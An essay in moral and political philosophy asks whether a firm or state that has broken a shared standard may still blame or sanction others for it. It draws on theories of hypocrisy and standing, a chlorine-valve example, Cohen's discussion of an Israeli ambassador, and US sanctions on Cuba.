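# May an actor that breaks a shared safety standard enforce it against others?

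## The question and the three complaints against a flawed enforcer

Governments, companies and professional bodies often penalise others for breaking standards they have not met themselves. For example, a state behind on its treaty obligations may press for sanctions on another state, or a firm may report a competitor for a lapse it shares. Moral philosophers treat such cases as a problem about the right to blame. Under the doctrine of "clean hands", courts may turn away a claimant guilty of related misconduct, and political theorists ask whether the enforcer is legitimate. All three ask how an actor's own unmet commitment (an unfulfilled duty or public promise under a shared standard) affects its right to enforce that standard against someone else.

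### Two firms and a missing valve

Suppose two chemical firms, Alder and Brook, store chlorine on opposite sides of the same town. Both have signed a trade association's pledge to fit an automatic shut-off valve to their tanks by the end of the year. The valve costs £300,000. Neither firm meets the deadline. In February Alder files a complaint against Brook, and the association fines Brook £50,000. Nobody files a complaint against Alder.

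Most people, and certainly Brook's managers, will feel that something is wrong here. It is harder to say what is wrong, because small changes to the story change the answer.

The strength of the objection to Alder depends on the part it plays. If Alder only tips off the association, an inspector can check Brook's tank herself, and what she finds does not depend on who sent her. If Alder testifies, the panel has to rely on its word, but panels usually deal with a biased witness by questioning him closely. The objection is stronger if Alder's director sits on the panel that decides the case, because she has discretion over the fine and could misuse it. She could impose a large fine to hurt a competitor, or a small one to set a convenient precedent for Alder's own missing valve.

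Alder might also pull out of an arrangement under which the two plants lend each other firefighters. A sanction is a burden that someone deliberately imposes on an actor for breaching a standard. Alder is therefore sanctioning Brook if it pulls out to make Brook suffer for the missing valve, but not if it simply thinks Brook's site is too dangerous for its crew. Even as a sanction, pulling out takes away only help that Alder was giving. A fine that Alder imposed and collected on its own authority would take something that belongs to Brook, and would need far more justification than a tip-off.

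It may also matter on whose behalf Alder acts. Ray (2025), in *In Their Name*, imagines an elected community representative who suspends some of a man's privileges after guests at his party damaged a neighbour's fence. She has little regard for the community's rules about noise and peace, she encouraged him to hold the party, and she lent him the sound system. Ray argues that she could hardly hold him to account on her own behalf, but that "Who are you to blame me?" fails as a reply when she acts for the community, because he answers to the community. She may still be unfit for the job, and the community may have good reason to replace her. On this view, Brook could object to having Alder's director on the panel and still have to answer to the panel. But the argument holds only while the director really acts for the association, and it would be harder to say that of a panel staffed entirely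 by firms without valves.

How Alder responds to its own lapse matters too. It might have hidden its missing valve while telling the local paper how seriously it takes safety. It might have admitted the lapse and done nothing. Or it might have admitted the lapse, asked the association to fine it as well as Brook, and booked a fitter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two traditions about hypocrisy, one of which treats it as pretence and the other as making an exception of oneself. Publicly admitting the lapse ends the pretence, but Alder still makes an exception of itself if it expects only Brook to be fined. If Alder asks to be fined too, it does neither, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a hypocrite, even though its tank is for the moment as dangerous as Brook's.

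Repair also affects how much criticism is still warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) cites Angela Smith's observation that others may have no grounds for further criticism when a wrongdoer already reproaches herself and is trying to change. Alder can use this point, and so can Brook if Brook has a valve on order.

The wording of the pledge also matters. If each firm promised to fit a valve only once the other had done so, neither has broken its promise to the other, and the fine has no basis, whoever asked for it. If Brook's deadline came first and Alder's duty began only when Brook had complied, Alder has no unmet commitment and enforces the pledge as a party in good standing. Such conditions determine what the firms owe each other, but they may not determine what either firm owes the people who live beside the tanks, who never agreed to wait.

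### Brook's guilt is a separate matter

Brook's tank still has no valve, whatever complaints Brook makes about Alder. If the chlorine escapes, it will harm the people downwind just as badly whether or not the firm that raised the alarm had a valve of its own.

This is the difference between guilt and standing. Guilt concerns what the target did, while standing is a particular actor's entitlement to blame or sanction the target for it. Lacey and Pickard (2020) describe the same division in the philosophical literature, where the blameworthiness of the person blamed is one condition and the standing of the blamer is another. In Vogt's account of the standing to punish, standing sets conditions on the source of a demand, not its content, so the idea is useful only where a demand can remain valid despite a defect in its source. Vogt thinks this is possible between private parties but not in criminal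 law, where the standing to punish is tied to the legitimacy of the law itself. Alder and Brook are private parties, and the demand "fit the valve" remains valid despite Alder's bad record.

Ray concludes that someone blamed by a person without standing may dismiss that person, but may not infer that he is blameless. Brook may tell Alder to look after its own tank, but may not tell the residents that the matter is closed. If the association threw out the complaint because of who had filed it, a resident could file the same complaint the next day. American constitutional law treats selective prosecution similarly. A defendant who raises it alleges that the prosecutor brought the charge for reasons the Constitution forbids, without contesting the charge itself.

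Sometimes, however, Alder's failure is relevant to Brook's guilt. If Alder has no valve because the only manufacturer has a two-year waiting list, then Alder's failure is evidence that Brook could not have complied either. If no signatory has ever fitted a valve and the association has never objected, Brook might argue that the pledge was never a working standard. In such cases, "you did it too" is a reason to think Brook did nothing wrong, and the association should consider it as a defence. In the original story, both firms could have bought the valve but chose to keep the money, so that defence fails.

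### What "hypocrite" can mean

O'Brien and Whelan write in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that people call many kinds of conduct hypocritical, and use the charge to deny the hypocrite standing to speak. When Brook's managers call Alder a hypocrite, they could mean any of three complaints, and each calls for a different remedy.

The complaint may be that Alder lacks standing, meaning that someone else may reproach Brook but Alder may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of blame recommends a minimal reading of standing as eligibility to blame, which leaves open what makes a blamer eligible and what follows if he is not. The usual ground for the complaint is that the blamer has committed a similar breach. Another is complicity, and Brook would have a stronger case if Alder's managers had talked Brook into putting off the purchase. A blamer can also lack standing because the matter is none of his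 business, but that will rarely apply between two signatories of the same pledge. Theories differ over what is wrong with hypocrisy, and some philosophers doubt that it takes away anyone's right to blame. Even those who think hypocritical blame is morally wrong need a further argument to show that its target may ignore it. Ray adds that standing probably comes in degrees, and that an enforcer may sometimes be justified, all things considered, in overriding the complaint. Alder can partly answer the complaint by admitting its own breach, and the association can avoid it entirely by having someone else bring the case.

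Another complaint is that the burden is shared unfairly. Brook is £50,000 poorer and must still buy a valve, while Alder has spent nothing and can use its savings to undercut Brook's prices. This complaint does not depend on Alder's tone or sincerity. It would remain if Alder had kept silent and an inspector of perfect character had fined Brook alone. It is related to the principle of fair play, under which those who accept a scheme's restrictions may demand that others who benefit from it accept them too. Alder cannot appeal to this principle because it has accepted no restriction in practice. Fining both firms or neither would remove the unfairness between them equally well, but the residents have an obvious reason to prefer fining both.

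Brook's managers may also mean that nobody should trust Alder with the power to punish, because its record is evidence of how it will behave. A firm that let its own deadline pass may excuse its friends, pursue its rivals, or lose interest in valves once the fine has served its commercial purpose. An apology does little to answer this worry. A rule that takes away Alder's discretion, such as a fixed fine, an outside inspector or a right of appeal, would help.

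Each complaint can arise without the other two. If Alder's chairman gives a scornful speech about Brook at the association's annual dinner and no fine follows, Brook can complain only about standing. If the outside inspector fines Brook but never fines Alder, and Alder has said nothing, Brook can complain only about unfairness. Finally, suppose Alder fitted its valve late, apologised and paid its own fine, and now asks for sole control over which plants the association inspects. Alder has answered the complaints about standing and unfairness, but Brook may still reasonably refuse.

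### The right to enforce and the belief in it

The worry about trust leads to the idea of legitimacy, which has two senses. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, write that an institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing non-compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls the second sense descriptive and traces it to Max Weber, who wanted to explain why people obey and left aside whether they ought to.

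Either kind can exist without the other. The trade association might have every right to fine Brook under rules that all its members freely signed, even if the members stop believing in it and stop paying after they hear about Alder's tank. Or the members might trust an association whose board quietly exempts its own plants. A poll of the members would measure only the descriptive kind. Belief still matters in practice, because an association without police depends on members who accept its rulings.

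An institution can also be legitimate without being fully just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can support together, and that refusing to support any unjust institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice requires effective institutions. An enforcer can therefore fall short of justice in some respects and still have the right to enforce.

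Buchanan and Keohane judge legitimacy partly by what they call institutional integrity. They hold that an institution's legitimacy is in serious doubt when there is a pattern of egregious disparity between its performance and its own stated procedures or goals. From such a pattern they infer that the people in charge are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that the institution has no means of correcting them. One of their examples is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food while UN sanctions stayed in place. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and more than half of the companies involved in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most damning charge, in their view, is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office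 followed the UN's prescribed procedures for accountability. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

This is a more exact version of Brook's worry about trust, but it has limits that Brook's managers might not like. Buchanan and Keohane write about international institutions, not rival firms, and they require a pattern, so one missed deadline is not enough. They also allow that an institution lacking integrity may still count as legitimate if it gives important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives are even less acceptable. If the town has no other inspector, an association run by laggards may be the best it can get.

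### Why a sanction can need more justification than blame, and sometimes less

Blame expresses condemnation of a wrong. Brook can ignore an angry letter from Alder, but a fine costs it £50,000 whether or not it respects Alder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) attributes the difficulty of justifying punishment to the fact that it is meant to burden the person punished and also condemns him. An enforcer who punishes therefore has to justify the burden as well as the condemnation. It also needs some authority to take the money and a fair way of establishing that the valve is missing, since a mistaken fine does material damage.

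Some sanctions carry little condemnation. A parking ticket can deter drivers or recover costs without expressing any moral view of the motorist. If Alder lacks only the standing to condemn, a flat charge for every unfitted valve might avoid an objection that would defeat a public reprimand. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of blame warns in general terms that answers about the ethics of blame do not automatically apply to sanctions and punishment. An enforcer could therefore have the standing to blame but no right to fine, or the reverse.

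The reverse is most plausible when third parties are in danger. In *Injustice and the right to punish*, Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019) write about unjust states and criminal offenders, and they insist that it matters who does the punishing. Yet they accept that a state whose injustice has undermined its standing to blame may keep some right to punish where this protects actual or potential victims of serious crime. Leaving those victims unprotected would be another failure by the state. Similarly, Alder already exposes the town to one unprotected chlorine tank, and keeping quiet about the other would not help the residents. The case for the fine then depends much more on what it does for people downwind than on Alder's moral record. Duus-Otterström and Kelly also warn that the target and the public may hear blame in a penalty even when the enforcer intends none.

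Appealing to the residents' safety also commits Alder to more than it may want. Safety justifies the fine only if the fine makes a valve more likely, so it would not justify a fine that used up the money Brook had set aside to buy one. The same argument applies equally to Alder's own tank, because its neighbours have the same claim to a valve and the same reason to want somebody fined.

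## An ambassador condemns terrorism: who may blame

On 1 May 2003 Zvi Shtauber, the Israeli ambassador to the United Kingdom, told BBC Radio 4 that no grievance could justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians. He conceded that the Palestinians had some legitimate grievances and said that attacks on Israeli soldiers would be a different matter. In *Casting the First Stone*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006) started from Shtauber's condemnation. He asked mainly whether a spokesman for Israel was in a position to make it, rather than whether it was true. Because Shtauber spoke for a state, the answer depended on Israel's record rather than his own.

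A person facing criticism can deny the act, or admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. Cohen was interested in people who instead dispute the critic's standing to condemn them in good faith, and he distinguished two ways of doing this.

One reply is "you do it too". In Cohen's example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at the club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. Unless Shapiro can show some relevant difference, he is in no position to condemn Goldstein, even if the criticism is sound. A Palestinian using this reply would say that Israeli forces kill civilians as well. Shtauber condemned *deliberate* targeting, which suggests how he would answer. Much then depends on whether killing civilians as a foreseen side effect differs enough from killing them on purpose.

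The other reply is "you're involved in it yourself". A Nazi officer who orders a soldier to commit a crime, on pain of death, cannot condemn him for obeying, although everyone else can. This is so even if the soldier should have refused and died. Cohen's ways of being involved include asking someone to do the deed, supplying the means and leaving him no reasonable alternative. The reply does not require that the critic has done anything similar, or even anything wrong. Against the ambassador, it would be that Israel's policies had left Palestinians with no other effective way to fight. Someone who thinks both replies are false about Israel can still agree that they would embarrass the ambassador if they were true.

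Cohen was himself condemning someone, and his own standing to do so was later challenged. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?* argues that he had no standing to voice his criticism because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger. This stretches the idea of standing rather far. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, treats blaming without good grounds as a separate fault from lacking standing. A critic who has relied on rumour can correct that by finding evidence, but evidence can't give standing to a critic who lacks it.

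### Does complicity count by itself?

Todd, who quotes Cohen at length, thinks the two replies amount to the same thing. Some of the phrases on Cohen's list, such as "you forced me to do it", may simply excuse the target, who then doesn't need to question the critic's standing. Todd thinks the others work only when the critic's involvement shows that he does not care about the values he is invoking.

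He compares two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Each sends a soldier called Thomas to check the fence, with orders to sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. Thomas sounds it, and the guards catch the prisoners and kill them. Steffen, a typical Nazi, obviously cannot blame Thomas for this. But Jonas secretly opposes the regime. He has to send somebody to keep up appearances, so he picks Thomas as the man most likely to let the prisoners go. Jonas gave the same order as Steffen and is as responsible for the result, yet it seems entirely acceptable for him to condemn Thomas for showing no mercy.

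Matt King offers a case on the other side. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next door to a superb ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks Charlie is badly placed to scold him even if choosing the restaurant wasn't wrong. Todd replies that Linus is really accusing Charlie of not caring enough about the diet. That reply seems hasty, since King allows that Charlie may have thought it important for Linus to face temptation, and a friend who meant well can still be the wrong person to scold. Perhaps the cases differ because Jonas had little choice about giving the order, whereas Charlie could have chosen another restaurant.

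If so, a government that freely chose policies it knew would provoke violence might have a complicity problem even if it sincerely abhorred the killing of civilians. On Todd's view, its critics would have to show that the abhorrence was insincere, which is much harder.

### What makes a critic a hypocrite

The "you do it too" reply needs to be stated more carefully, because nearly everyone has at some point done most of the things they blame others for. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller defend what they call the nonhypocrisy condition, under which a person has the standing to blame someone for violating a norm only if she is not hypocritical about violations of that norm.

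In Fritz and Miller's main example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and Jeff reproaches Kate. Jeff's cheating does not make him a hypocrite if he feels remorse and blames himself as well. A critic who did not blame herself at the time may not be a hypocrite either. Laura once made a rude remark to a colleague, thought nothing of it, and forgot it, but she has since become more considerate and would blame herself if she remembered. Fritz and Miller therefore define hypocrisy by a person's present dispositions. A hypocrite has culpably violated a norm and is disposed to blame other people but not herself for violating it, with no good reason for the difference.

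A critic who meets the condition may still lack standing because the matter is none of their business. Fritz and Miller also accept that someone who fails the condition, and so lacks standing, should still blame if silence would have dire enough consequences. This concession may matter more for an enforcer than the condition itself.

### Two arguments from equality

Macalester Bell, who rejects the nonhypocrisy condition, points out that people blame others in mean, petty and arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that a petty critic has lost the right to criticise. Anyone who thinks a hypocrite loses that right has to explain why hypocrisy differs from these other faults.

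R. Jay Wallace's explanation appeals to the equal standing of persons. It runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has an interest in protection from blame and from the social disapproval it brings.
2. People who flout moral standards lose that protection.
3. Someone who blames another person treats him as having lost it, and so owes it to him to give up the same protection for similar wrongs of his own. This commits the blamer to scrutinising his own conduct.
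4. A hypocrite disregards the other person's interest in avoiding disapproval while continuing to guard his own.
5. He therefore treats the other person as less than an equal, which makes it objectionable for him to blame.

Fritz and Miller object that this explanation fits only blame that affects its target. If Jeff fumes about Kate in private, she suffers no disapproval, yet Wallace himself thinks private hypocrisy is objectionable. Todd adds that people blame fictional villains, such as King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, to whom they owe nothing. He also questions the commitment to self-scrutiny. Suppose a friend promises to pick you up from the airport and doesn't show up. If every act of blame requires self-scrutiny, then however reliable you are, you do wrong if you get angry before examining your own record. But if the duty is only to examine yourself from time to time, a hypocrite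 might already have done so.

These are good objections to a theory of all blame, but they are weaker when the blame is public. An ambassador who condemns someone on the radio, or a firm that files a complaint, intends the target to feel the blame. It seems right that anyone who blames others in this way should be ready to accept the same blame for the same offence.

Fritz and Miller want to cover private blame too, so they start from the hypocrite's disposition and leave its effects aside:

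1. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others but not herself for violating a norm, without a good reason.
2. In having this disposition, she rejects the impartiality of morality, at least implicitly.
3. To reject the impartiality of morality is to reject the equality of persons.
4. The equality of persons is what gives anyone the right to blame.
5. A person who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
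6. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for violating that norm.

The argument for forfeiture uses the case of a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. He cannot appeal to a relationship he has rejected. This would also explain why hypocrisy differs from arrogance, since an arrogant critic may be willing to blame herself. But the analogy is not very close, because the son knew what he was leaving, whereas many hypocrites have deceived themselves and sincerely believe that everyone is equal.

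Rossi (2018), in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, doubts that all hypocrites have the disposition. Molière's Tartuffe fakes piety to improve his position and seduce his benefactor's wife. He condemns others for religious failings without caring about them, so on Rossi's understanding of blame he only pretends to blame anyone. Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher, publicly supported a ban on same-sex marriage while secretly having sex with a male escort. If Haggard blamed himself intensely in private, as Rossi asks us to suppose, he would still have been a hypocrite, but the argument would not apply to him.

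Favouritism raises another problem. Olivia, who is besotted with Paige, blames herself and everyone else for lying, but never Paige. Fritz and Miller accept that by their reasoning Olivia loses the standing to blame any liar. Todd does not find this credible. He imagines the terrorists who attacked Paris and Orlando complaining that their Western critics had hardly noticed a similar attack in Turkey ten months earlier. The complaint might be fair, but it would be bizarre if it obliged anyone to keep quiet about Paris. It would be different if the terrorists said that their critics also killed civilians, through the governments they knowingly supported. The critics would have to deny that to go on blaming the terrorists as before.

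Todd concludes that a partial critic still has the right to blame but exercises it unfairly. Similarly, if the trade association fines Brook for its missing valve and lets Alder off, Brook can demand that it fine Alder too, but it does not follow that the association has lost the right to fine anybody.

### People who are too hard on themselves

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues against the appeal to equality using the opposite of hypocrisy, which he calls hypercrisy. Tierney describes his example in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*. Adrian has stolen $10 from a rich person and blames himself severely. Beth has stolen everything a poor person owned, and Adrian mildly disapproves. Adrian treats people unequally for no good reason, just as a hypocrite does. But Beth can hardly use his harshness toward himself as a reason to tell him to be quiet. If Adrian can deny equality and keep his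 standing to blame, then denying equality cannot be why hypocrites lose theirs. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that hypocrites lack standing because they do not take the norm seriously.

Tierney replies that this explanation has the same problem. A man might punish himself for the smallest white lie yet barely mind when others tell harmful ones, because he loathes himself and cares little about honesty. He too fails to take the norm seriously, yet he seems to keep his standing to blame other liars.

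Tierney also thinks Lippert-Rasmussen has described only half of the contrast. When friends ask someone like Adrian whether he would treat another person this way, they may be questioning his standing to blame *himself*. A hypocrite does have that standing, since people encourage him to blame himself. Tierney argues that a complete theory would have to explain all of this, and that neither the appeal to equality nor the appeal to seriousness does so as it stands.

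Her reply does not save the equality argument, because it does not answer Lippert-Rasmussen's objection. Adrian and Olivia both treat people unequally, yet both seem to keep the standing to blame a thief or a liar. That suggests people damage their standing by favouring themselves in particular.

The arguments from equality are also hard to apply to governments and companies, which are not persons in the relevant sense. Perhaps the legal equality of states could take the place of equality between persons. But someone would have to show that a state's right to complain about a broken treaty rests on that equality, when it might just as well rest on the fact that the other party signed the treaty.

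### Commitment, and what it takes to show it

Todd's own explanation is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's:

1. A person has the standing to blame someone for acting against a value if and only if she is committed to that value.
2. Commitment means endorsing the value as a genuine one and having at least some motivation to act on it.
3. Having done the same thing, or having helped the target to do it, is often good evidence that a critic lacks this commitment.
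4. So a critic with such a record often lacks standing, but because of what the record reveals.

Todd tests this with three shopkeepers who are furious about a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops himself. Sebastian keeps setting out to steal, but his car breaks down or the shop is closed. Samuel would like to steal but has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance. Todd thinks none of them has standing to be angry, because only luck separates them.

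Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, disagrees with Todd about people who merely would do wrong in other circumstances. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a German who emigrated to Argentina in 1930 lived harmlessly there, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. Todd's principle would deny this man the standing to condemn the officers. Isserow thinks such a rule would silence far too many people, since many would behave badly under enough pressure. In her view, a critic's lack of commitment undermines their standing only once they have shown it, though they need not have shown it by doing the same thing they condemn. A man who routinely makes sexist remarks cannot blame a senior colleague for passing over a woman for promotion, even if he has never had a promotion to give. Sebastian has shown his lack of commitment by setting out to steal, and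 perhaps Samuel has too, if he talks about it.

Isserow's restriction looks right for enforcement, whether or not it holds for private blame. Nobody can check what a firm would have done under a different deadline, and a rival under investigation could always allege that the firm would have broken the standard.

Todd admits he cannot say why commitment should be necessary, and suggests it may be a basic moral fact. His standard is also rather easy to meet. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who lies frequently through weakness of will and feels awful every time. She plainly endorses honesty and has some motivation to be honest, so by Todd's standard she may blame other liars. By the same reasoning, a firm could sincerely believe in shut-off valves, always find something more urgent to buy, and keep its standing for years. This may be right about blame, but it is a poor guide to who should impose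 fines. Shmuel Nili instead treats motives as something an actor needs to carry out certain actions responsibly.

Rossi's "commitment account" differs from Todd's despite its name. For Rossi, a hypocrite may be wholly sincere. In the Bible, King David is outraged to hear of a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb, and his indignation seems genuine, although he has himself taken another man's wife and caused the man's death. What matters is how the hypocrite presents himself and how he responds to criticism. He meets three conditions:

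1. He is responsible for failing to respond properly to some norm, good or ideal.
2. He is disposed to communicate commitment to it.
3. He is not disposed to accept blame from others for his failure, and has no good reason for this.

The words "no good reason" exempt people like Hans, a customs official in Nazi Germany who professes loyalty to the regime while secretly granting visas to Jews. He would rightly deny everything if accused.

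This account suits organisations better than Todd's does. An outsider can rarely tell whether a company is sincere, but can see whether it has publicly endorsed a standard and whether it lets anyone hold it to account. Rossi also includes non-moral norms, so technical standards would count. Still, a definition of hypocrisy does not by itself explain why someone who refuses to accept blame should lose the right to blame others. Wallace's idea that a blamer must give up his own protection would fill that gap quite well.

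### The wrong faults

Matt King thinks the hypocrite's mistake is one of attention. Put at its simplest:

1. A wrongdoer should give priority to his own faults.
2. A hypocrite attends to other people's faults and neglects his own.
3. So he is attending to the wrong faults, and we can criticise him for it without supposing that he has lost a right.

Todd replies to people who think a hypocrite's only fault is that he doesn't blame himself. A colleague who never replies to emails on time, and never reproaches himself for it, is already annoying. He becomes more annoying when he complains about *your* late reply, so the complaint must be wrong too. King could agree, since the colleague's attention is misdirected when he complains.

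King's view has the advantage of allowing for urgency. If Brook's tank is leaking chlorine and Alder's merely lacks a valve, Alder should deal with Brook's tank first, and nobody could accuse it of attending to the wrong problem. The view is less helpful with large organisations, because they can attend to more at once than a person can. A government can repair its own record in one ministry while drafting sanctions in another.

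### Is hypocritical blame better than silence?

Bell doubts that standing belongs in the ethics of blame at all. If only people who had never done anything similar could blame, almost nobody could, and wrongdoers would escape criticism. She also holds that blame can teach and motivate its target whoever it comes from, since we can learn from corrupt people as well as good ones. Daniela Dover also defends hypocritical criticism.

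Fritz and Miller reply that their condition does not require a spotless record, as Jeff's remorse shows, and that Bell has confused the value of blaming with the right to blame. Both replies are fair, but the second settles less than it might seem to. If blame can be worth giving even when the blamer has no right to give it, an enforcer that knows it lacks standing still has to decide whether to speak, and it will need to consider the consequences Bell describes.

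Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, agrees with much of this but does not share Bell's scepticism. He thinks accurate and proportionate blame from a hypocrite is often better than silence, because it may prompt its target to reflect, apologise and make amends. He still considers such blame wrong, because the hypocrite could do something even better.

In Upadhyaya's example, Amy and Blake have each abused someone in public. Amy insulted her victim's race and Blake insulted his victim's caste. Blake may do some good if he rebukes Amy and refuses to discuss his own conduct, but he should be willing to reason with her about both insults and what each of them now owes their victim. Upadhyaya expects such conversations to have several advantages. Blake knows from experience how someone comes to insult a person this way and how hard it is to apologise for it. Amy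 is less likely to get defensive with a critic who doesn't claim to be morally better, and Blake is less likely to exaggerate her fault when they are also discussing his. Upadhyaya also thinks the joint effort has some value even if each would have reformed just as well alone.

He does not claim that it always works, and he allows that Amy and Blake might end up rationalising each other's behaviour. This is a serious danger with firms. Alder and Brook could share useful information about valves and suppliers, but they could just as easily agree that the deadline had been unrealistic. The residents, who would have no part in that conversation, might prefer that one firm complain to the inspector about the other, even hypocritically.

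### Getting standing back

Fritz and Miller hold that a person regains the standing to blame others when she stops being disposed to exempt herself. Twenty years after the exam, Jeff may blame Kate if he has come to blame himself, but not merely because time has passed. He may blame her even if he has forgotten what he did, as long as he would feel guilty if he remembered it.

Todd considers Paul, who at 25 abandons his wife and baby to tour the world, but later reconciles with them and becomes a devoted husband and father. At 45 he is indignant when another young man does the same. A referee thought that "Who are you to blame him?" would still be a good reply. Todd disagrees, because Paul is now committed to the right values, but thinks Paul's past should affect how he blames. He cannot, for example, profess astonishment that anyone could do such a thing. He may also have had to wait years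 before others trusted his moral judgement. Todd compares him to a film critic who raves about a terrible film and does not regain her readers' confidence just by admitting the mistake. For a firm that wants a say in enforcing rules, regaining trust, which takes longer, probably matters more than regaining the standing to blame.

Admitting fault may also not be enough. Rossi distinguishes agreeing that blame is correct from submitting to it. Haggard may well have agreed with his critics in private, but he hid what he was doing and so escaped the penalties. A company that confesses in a press release agrees with its critics, but it submits to them by letting an inspector in and paying the fine. Willingness to submit counts for little if it appears only after exposure. Rossi notes that we would not describe a crafty criminal as disposed to accept punishment just because he might plead guilty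 if caught.

None of these writers makes repair a strict condition of regaining standing. But most of their examples, such as a rude remark or an exam, concern wrongs that are over, and failure to meet a commitment usually continues. Every month that Alder could fit a valve and does not, its motivation to do so becomes harder to believe in, whatever it has admitted.

### How alike must the faults be?

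Fritz and Miller define norms broadly. Cheating on a spelling quiz and cheating on the LSAT violate the same norm against cheating, but a history of bar fights would not make Jeff a hypocrite for condemning cheating on exams. They treat the recency, frequency and gravity of a critic's own wrongs only as evidence of whether she blames herself for them. Frequent lying suggests that a person does not blame herself for lying, but the example of Nina shows that this inference can fail.

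This has the awkward result that Jeff may be a hypocrite when he blames Kate for cheating on the LSAT if he once cheated on one question of a spelling quiz and has never felt bad about it. Fritz and Miller accept this, though they leave open that his hypocrisy might be only a minor fault. It would be more natural to say, as Ray does, that standing comes in degrees and that a small lapse reduces a critic's standing slightly. A state that filed a treaty report late would then keep most of its standing to complain about one that had built the weapon the treaty forbids.

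The breadth of the norm also matters for the ambassador. An Israeli spokesman can deny that Israel has broken a norm against deliberately killing civilians, but Israel needs a good answer to "you do it too" if the norm forbids killing civilians more generally. Each side will prefer the description that suits its case. Upadhyaya's more practical test is whether the two wrongs call for similar responses from those who committed them. For the ambassador, this would mean asking what each side owes the families of the civilians it has killed. If both owe compensation and a change in how they fight, the wrongs are probably similar enough that the ambassador must address Israel's own record before condemning anyone else's.

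## From blame to sanctions: Cuba and the punishment of the poor

On 1 May 2026 President Trump signed an executive order authorising sanctions on people responsible for repression in Cuba and for threats to American security. Less than three weeks later the State Department used it to sanction eleven officials and three government bodies. *Sanciones para contrarrestar las amenazas del régimen cubano* (Martí Noticias, 2026) reproduces the department's list, which includes the national police, the interior ministry, and the ministers of justice, energy and communications. The department froze whatever they own in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them, according to Mangalorean's *US sanctions 11 Cuban officials, agencies*.

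These measures added to a much broader campaign. In January Trump had threatened tariffs on any country that sold or gave Cuba oil. On 5 November his administration cleared the way for sanctions on whole sectors of the economy, including electronics and manufacturing. By then power cuts on the island were lasting more than 24 hours, as Amiri (2026) reported in *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers*. Besides citing repression, Washington accuses Cuba of letting countries such as Russia and China use the island to spy on the United States, according to Deutschlandfunk's *US-Regierung bringt neue Sanktionen gegen Kuba auf den Weg* (2026).

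Cuba's government could answer the charge of repression by pointing to American police and prisons. Anyone who thinks hypocrites lose the right to blame might agree that this embarrasses the officials who condemn Cuba. But it doesn't follow that those officials should unfreeze the accounts or let the oil through.

### Fabre's threshold

The philosopher Cécile Fabre raised the objection in *Economic Statecraft* (2018), in a passage that Nili quotes in *Waving the Banner of Democracy* (2024). Her argument runs roughly like this:

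1. Successive American administrations have condemned Cuba's human rights record and used it to justify sanctions.
2. The same administrations have committed grievous human rights violations against African Americans, through stop-and-search, the classification of offences, and decisions about prosecution and sentencing.
3. These violations are less wrong than what Castro's officials have done to Cubans.
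4. They are still wrong enough to cross a threshold beyond which a government lacks the standing to condemn.
5. So when American officials condemn Cuba, they hold it to a double standard and claim a moral superiority they don't have.

The third step makes this view unusually strict. People who reply "you do it too" normally mean that the critic is about as bad as they are, but Fabre accepts that the United States is not as bad as Cuba. She therefore needs the threshold, and if it is low, there may be few governments that can condemn anyone.

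Ray proposes a different rule, under which someone lacks standing over a wrong only if they lack concern for wrongs at least as serious. A pickpocket may therefore hold a murderer to account, though a murderer may not do the same to a thief. If Cuba's wrongs are worse, this rule would allow American officials to condemn them, unless the American penal system also shows indifference to wrongs that serious. Ray's rule seems better where one side's wrongs are much worse than the other's, but it is less clear which rule is better where both governments have done serious harm.

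Fabre's conclusion is also narrower than it appears, because it concerns only what American officials may say. Nili observes that she is mainly interested in the attitudes, rather than the policies, that democracies may adopt towards autocracies. If a president stopped mentioning human rights and defended the same measures purely on security grounds, he would no longer be condemning anyone. Fabre's objection would then no longer apply, even though the power cuts would continue.

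### Nili's three puzzles

Nili wants to explain how a government's hypocrisy could count against the policy itself. He assumes that hypocrisy could be at most one reason against a sanction, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He sets out three puzzles.

He calls the first the inaction puzzle. If a government fails to stop its own police from using illegal force, why should that weaken its reasons to refuse to sell arms to a brutal dictator? Doing nothing abroad because of its failure at home would leave the dictator's victims worse off without helping anyone at home.

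The ambivalence puzzle is that people can see wrongdoers use the charge of hypocrisy to change the subject, yet suspect that the wrongdoers have a point.

The preemption puzzle is that admitting fault rarely disarms critics in international politics, though one would expect it to. Secretary of State Antony Blinken made such an admission in February 2021, weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, when National Public Radio asked him whether foreign counterparts questioned America's right to lecture them. He conceded that recent events had tarnished the country's ability to promote democracy, but thought there was strength in confronting its faults openly.

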